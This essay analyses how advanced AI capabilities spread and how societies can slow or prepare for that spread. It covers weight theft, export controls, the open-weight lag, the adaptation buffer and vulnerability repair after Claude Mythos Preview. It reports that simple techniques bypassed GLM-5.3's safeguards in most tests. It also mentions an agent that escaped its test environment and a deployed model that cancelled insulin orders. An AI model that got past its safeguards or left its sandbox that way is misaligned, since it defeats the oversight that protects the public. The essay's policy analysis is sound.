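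Model weights are much larger than text answers, so a provider can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still serve users. At ten megabits per second, one terabyte takes about nine days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. If the thief first compresses the model to a quarter of its size, the time falls to a little over two days. The limit helps only if someone is watching, and it does not stop an employee who can carry a drive out of the building.

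American export law protects model weights less than the chips used to train them, although weights are far easier to move. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. Removing the control matters little for theft, since a thief would never have applied for a licence, but it could have stopped a company from voluntarily placing its weights in a country with poor security.

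### Rules on hosting platforms

Once weights are public, the websites that distribute them are among the few places where controls can still apply. A platform can delete models whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. 10a Labs counted about eleven new ones a day in early 2026, and a small team could review them all at that rate. However, uploaders would soon learn to leave that claim out of their descriptions, and the platform would then have to test the models themselves.

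Platform rules may do more to limit the spread of less-aligned models than to prevent deliberate misuse, even though supporters usually justify them by pointing to criminals. If a platform removes a model, a malicious user who wants it will get it from another site, but a careless user may not notice that it is gone. Many developers build on models stripped of their safeguards because one popular registry offers them by default, and they would probably accept a safer default just as readily.

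Rules against stripped models would still miss the model that cancelled the insulin orders. Nobody had advertised it as unsafe, and it might have refused every harmful request in a standard test. To act on a model like that, a platform would need reports from the businesses where it had failed.

### People who already have permission

All these controls are meant to separate people who have permission from people who don't. Careless operators such as the office manager usually have permission, so the controls rarely stop them.

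Some people with permission to use a restricted model are malicious. Suppose 150 approved organisations each give 20 employees access. If one in a thousand of those 3,000 people would abuse the model for money or revenge, three such people have access. Identity checks can't stop them because they use their real identities, but logs and limits on each person's use can reduce the damage.

The head of an AI company already controls the chips, the accounts and the weights, so better protection against outsiders doesn't restrict him. Trained refusals might, because the ordinary version of the model would probably refuse to help him seize power. He would need a version without refusals, like those developers keep for testing. A company could require several people to approve any use of that version and keep a record that he can't erase. He would then need accomplices, and some of them might talk.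 This protection lasts only as long as he can't replace the people who enforce it, which is why some researchers also want outside auditors and public reporting on how companies use their own models.

Refusals help much less when the abuse consists of ordinary tasks. An official who wants to track dissidents can have a model sort travel records and summarise messages, and each task looks like it could be legitimate police work. A government may also be able to take control of a model by law and then decide who has permission. Restraint then has to come from courts, legislatures and voters, or from employees who refuse to take part.

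## Slowing the spread or preparing for it

Limits on chips, accounts and model weights can delay the spread of an AI capability but rarely prevent it permanently. Supporters of these limits want governments to extend the delay as long as possible. Critics expect the delay to be short whatever governments do, and would rather make software, public health and ordinary businesses harder to damage. Both arguments depend on the length of the delay, which several groups now measure.

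### The measured lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by combining many benchmarks into one index. They note the day a developer published a model's weights, then find the first day that customers could use a hosted model with the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for releases since May 2024. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. Nobody had published better weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

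Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability and reports an average over several months. To measure hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses another Epoch AI index, while AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds results from new, better-defended networks.

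| Ability | Source and date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best models | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, judging by release dates |

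The two general figures differ partly because the lag is measured at different times. Suppose a new leading open-weight model came out every 90 days, always 64 days behind. Between releases, the lag would grow from 64 days to 154, averaging 109, close to Epoch AI's four months. The 64-day figure matters more to defenders, because that is how long they have before anyone can download the ability.

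The lag isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts it at about three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in 2026. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and has stayed roughly the same since.

### From test scores to dangerous abilities

Developers can train models on public benchmarks, or on material that resembles them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from some time after January 2025, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. If private benchmarks are the better guide, the headline figures understate how far behind open-weight models are.

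The measured lag also starts late. Lambert points out in *GLM-5.3*, an article on his blog Interconnects, that American companies tend to take months to release a model. An ability may therefore exist inside a laboratory well before the lag begins, but the extra months help defenders only if the laboratory tells them about the ability.

Safeguards make the lag less relevant to a criminal. If a hosted model reliably refuses to help him, he gains nothing from its high score, and he gets the ability only when someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but their GLM-5.3 result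 fits what other testers have found with open-weight models.

It is also unclear when an ability counts as widely available. Running one of AISI's simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so price is not a major obstacle. Privacy may be an obstacle, because the largest open-weight models won't run on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, so a criminal who will only use his own desktop computer may have to wait several months longer than one who will rent a server.

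An average lag is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

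The evidence is thinnest for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports second-hand that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models on biology tasks. That lag on computer tasks doesn't show how soon someone could do the laboratory work, which the trials with novices suggest is a separate obstacle.

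### The case for restriction

The best-known case for slowing the spread is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to deter each other from trying to dominate through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the paper proposes nonproliferation, modelled on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips somewhat as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect their weights from theft, and providers would check customers who want the most dangerous abilities.

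People who favour slowing the spread doubt that defence can keep up in every field. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and power stations and water systems often run on old software that operators are slow to patch. If attackers have a lasting advantage in such fields, warning people doesn't help much unless it gives them time to act.

The comparison with uranium fits chips better than model weights, because a thief can copy weights and share them with everyone. So the proposal depends heavily on acting before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

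How much delay is enough depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. If a dangerous ability would spread in six months and the factories needed to defend against it take three years to build, a control that adds two and a half years would give them time to be finished, while one that adds three months would hardly help. The rough estimate for export controls is that halving China's share of advanced computing would add three or four months. That could help a software company finish its repairs, but a country that needed new vaccine factories would require much stricter controls.

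### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against relying on restriction in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. As training costs fell, a government trying to keep an AI capability from spreading would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, and eventually ordinary computers. Toner considers this unrealistic and dangerously intrusive.

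She proposes making better use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. The leading laboratories' tests give an early look at what many people will soon be able to do. In that time, governments can find out who is exposed, defenders can use the new ability themselves, and companies can fix what it threatens. Some of the buffer always goes to waste:

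usable time = buffer − time before defenders can start − time for defences to reach people

Restricting access to a model can delay the spread of its capabilities and give society more time to prepare, so the two approaches are compatible up to a point. For example, a provider that gives a model to hospitals' software suppliers two months before everyone else is both restricting access and helping society adapt. The dispute is about the later stages, when further delay would require monitoring what people do on their own computers.

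#### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy from a different starting point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new tool. They also think a model often can't recognise misuse. A persuasive email may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on how the sender uses it. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the theft no matter which model or person wrote the email.

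They argue that nonproliferation would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They prefer resilience, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines as society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker for both threat models than for the economy as a whole. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new system, but a criminal doesn't, and the office manager installed her ordering model after one afternoon's trial. Filters also work best against attacks frequent enough for defenders to learn from. A society can adapt to a million fraudulent emails, but an engineered pandemic may do irreparable harm the first time.

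Some security specialists have concluded that adapting to AI-enabled hacking is the only practical option. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, since they can turn to open ones, and that policy should focus on the consequences. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sees the same belief behind a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Rescorla adds that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may continue to for some time.

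### One buffer, April to November 2026

The race to repair software before attackers got a model like Mythos Preview shows how a buffer works. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and some defenders in Project Glasswing could start repairs at once.

The end of the buffer is less certain. Fasano and colleagues say that similarly capable open-weight models arrived with GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, about 143 days after the buffer began. Barry's index suggests otherwise, because it puts GLM-5.3 level with models from six or seven months earlier, in January or February, when Mythos Preview wasn't yet public. AISI's results support a later date of 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would make the buffer 211 days.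 A reasonable estimate is therefore between five and seven months.

Defenders fixed many vulnerabilities in that time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs with the help of an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one later release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better techniques for directing the models and filtering their results, so access to the model was only part of the reason.

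Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across all the software in Project Glasswing. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders knew of 10,000 flaws on the first day, repaired 50 a day, and needed 30 days to get each repair to users.

| End of the buffer | Length | Usable time | Flaws repaired in time | Flaws still open |
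|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, late August | 143 days | 113 days | 5,650 | 4,350 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 211 days | 181 days | 9,050 | 950 |

On these numbers, 68 more days would remove most of the remaining danger. Doubling the repair rate to 100 a day would do even better, because defenders would finish early in either case. Funding maintainers can therefore substitute for delay, at least in software.

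#### A second, shorter race

Repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox is open source, so the repaired code may be public before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing per version. It had 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

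So defenders may have months to look for flaws but less than two days once they publish a fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Google's Chrome already update weekly. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, so good defences still help. The researchers warn that a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

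#### How bad was it?

Lambert wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. After the wave of serious disclosures in October, he became nervous about this claim but largely stood by it. He now expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software rather than a collapse.

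The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are some evidence against the worst predictions. They are much weaker evidence about what would have followed an April release, because by August defenders had already spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview, whereas an April release would have given everyone the model on the same day. Attackers may also need time to turn a new ability into a campaign, and spies don't disclose their successful operations.

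### Defences for attackers and for careless operators

Some defences work even when nobody knows who or what is behind the danger. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. This can stop an order from a terrorist, a reckless student or an AI agent acting on its own. Fixing a security flaw likewise keeps out both a criminal and an agent that has left its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. Neither measure would have protected the clinics' insulin supply, because the ordering model already had permission to cancel orders.

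| Defence | Against an attacker | Against careless use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Blocks a material he needs | Catches some reckless research | He needs only one seller that doesn't screen |
| Repairing software | Closes a way in | Stops agents that break into other systems | Old equipment and slow updates |
| Incident reporting | Reveals new kinds of attack | Warns others who run the same model | Many failures go unnoticed |
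| Liability for operators | Very little | Makes firms pay for harm to others | Hard to trace, and small firms can't pay |
| Limits on what agents may do | Very little, since he sets his own limits | Caps the damage from one mistake | People approve requests without reading them |
| Backups and reserve stocks | Shorten the disruption | Shorten the disruption | Expensive, and no help to people already dead |

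Limits on what agents can do are probably the easiest protection against careless use. A small program outside the model could refuse to cancel more than five orders without a person's approval. It would work equally well with the original model and a derivative five generations removed, so nobody would have to know which faults the derivative had inherited.

The invented figures for the diffusion account allow a rough estimate of what human approval would cost. Each firm's model does 1,000 tasks a day, and the firm expects to lose about $3,600 a year from serious failures, while its customers expect to lose about $36,000. If 2% of tasks need approval, including all the dangerous ones, and each approval takes ten seconds, the firm spends about 20 hours a year on approvals, or $600 at $30 an hour. If the person approving them catches nine in ten dangerous actions, expected losses fall by about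 $3,200 for the firm and $32,000 for its customers. The office manager would gain by adding the check, but she might not know that, and she might stop reading the requests after a thousand harmless ones.

Incident reporting matters because no single firm sees enough failures to recognise a pattern. The more failures firms report, the sooner investigators can identify a faulty model. If there are ten serious failures a day across all firms and investigators need five similar reports, a 5% reporting rate gives them enough after ten days and 100 failures. At 0.5%, it takes 100 days and 1,000 failures. The reports also have to name the exact model, which is a good reason to keep records of where derivatives come from.

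The adaptation buffer gives less warning of careless use than of attacks, because a laboratory's tests can't reveal faults that people add to a model later. Regulators could still use the buffer to decide which actions need approval and who has to report failures, since they can write those rules without knowing the faults in advance.

### Where defence is too slow

Defence is weakest against a pathogen that spreads quickly between people. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and then injected into each person. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast.

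Suppose health officials detect an outbreak at 100 infections, the number of infections doubles every five days, and a vaccine is ready in 100 days. Twenty doublings would turn 100 infections into about 105 million. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but even a vaccine developed three times as fast as the COVID-19 one could come too late. If masks, better ventilation and quarantine stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be about 102,000 infections after the same 100 days.

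Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument is strongest here. Screening DNA orders can fail if one seller is careless, and a measured lag of a few months is far too short to build a new public-health system. Toner's objection still applies, because the controls would have to last for years while training costs kept falling. The difficulty of laboratory work may provide some of those years, but the evidence in both directions is too weak to count on it.

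Governments can start preparing before a dangerous model appears. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would help against almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered, so governments can pay for both without knowing which disease is coming.
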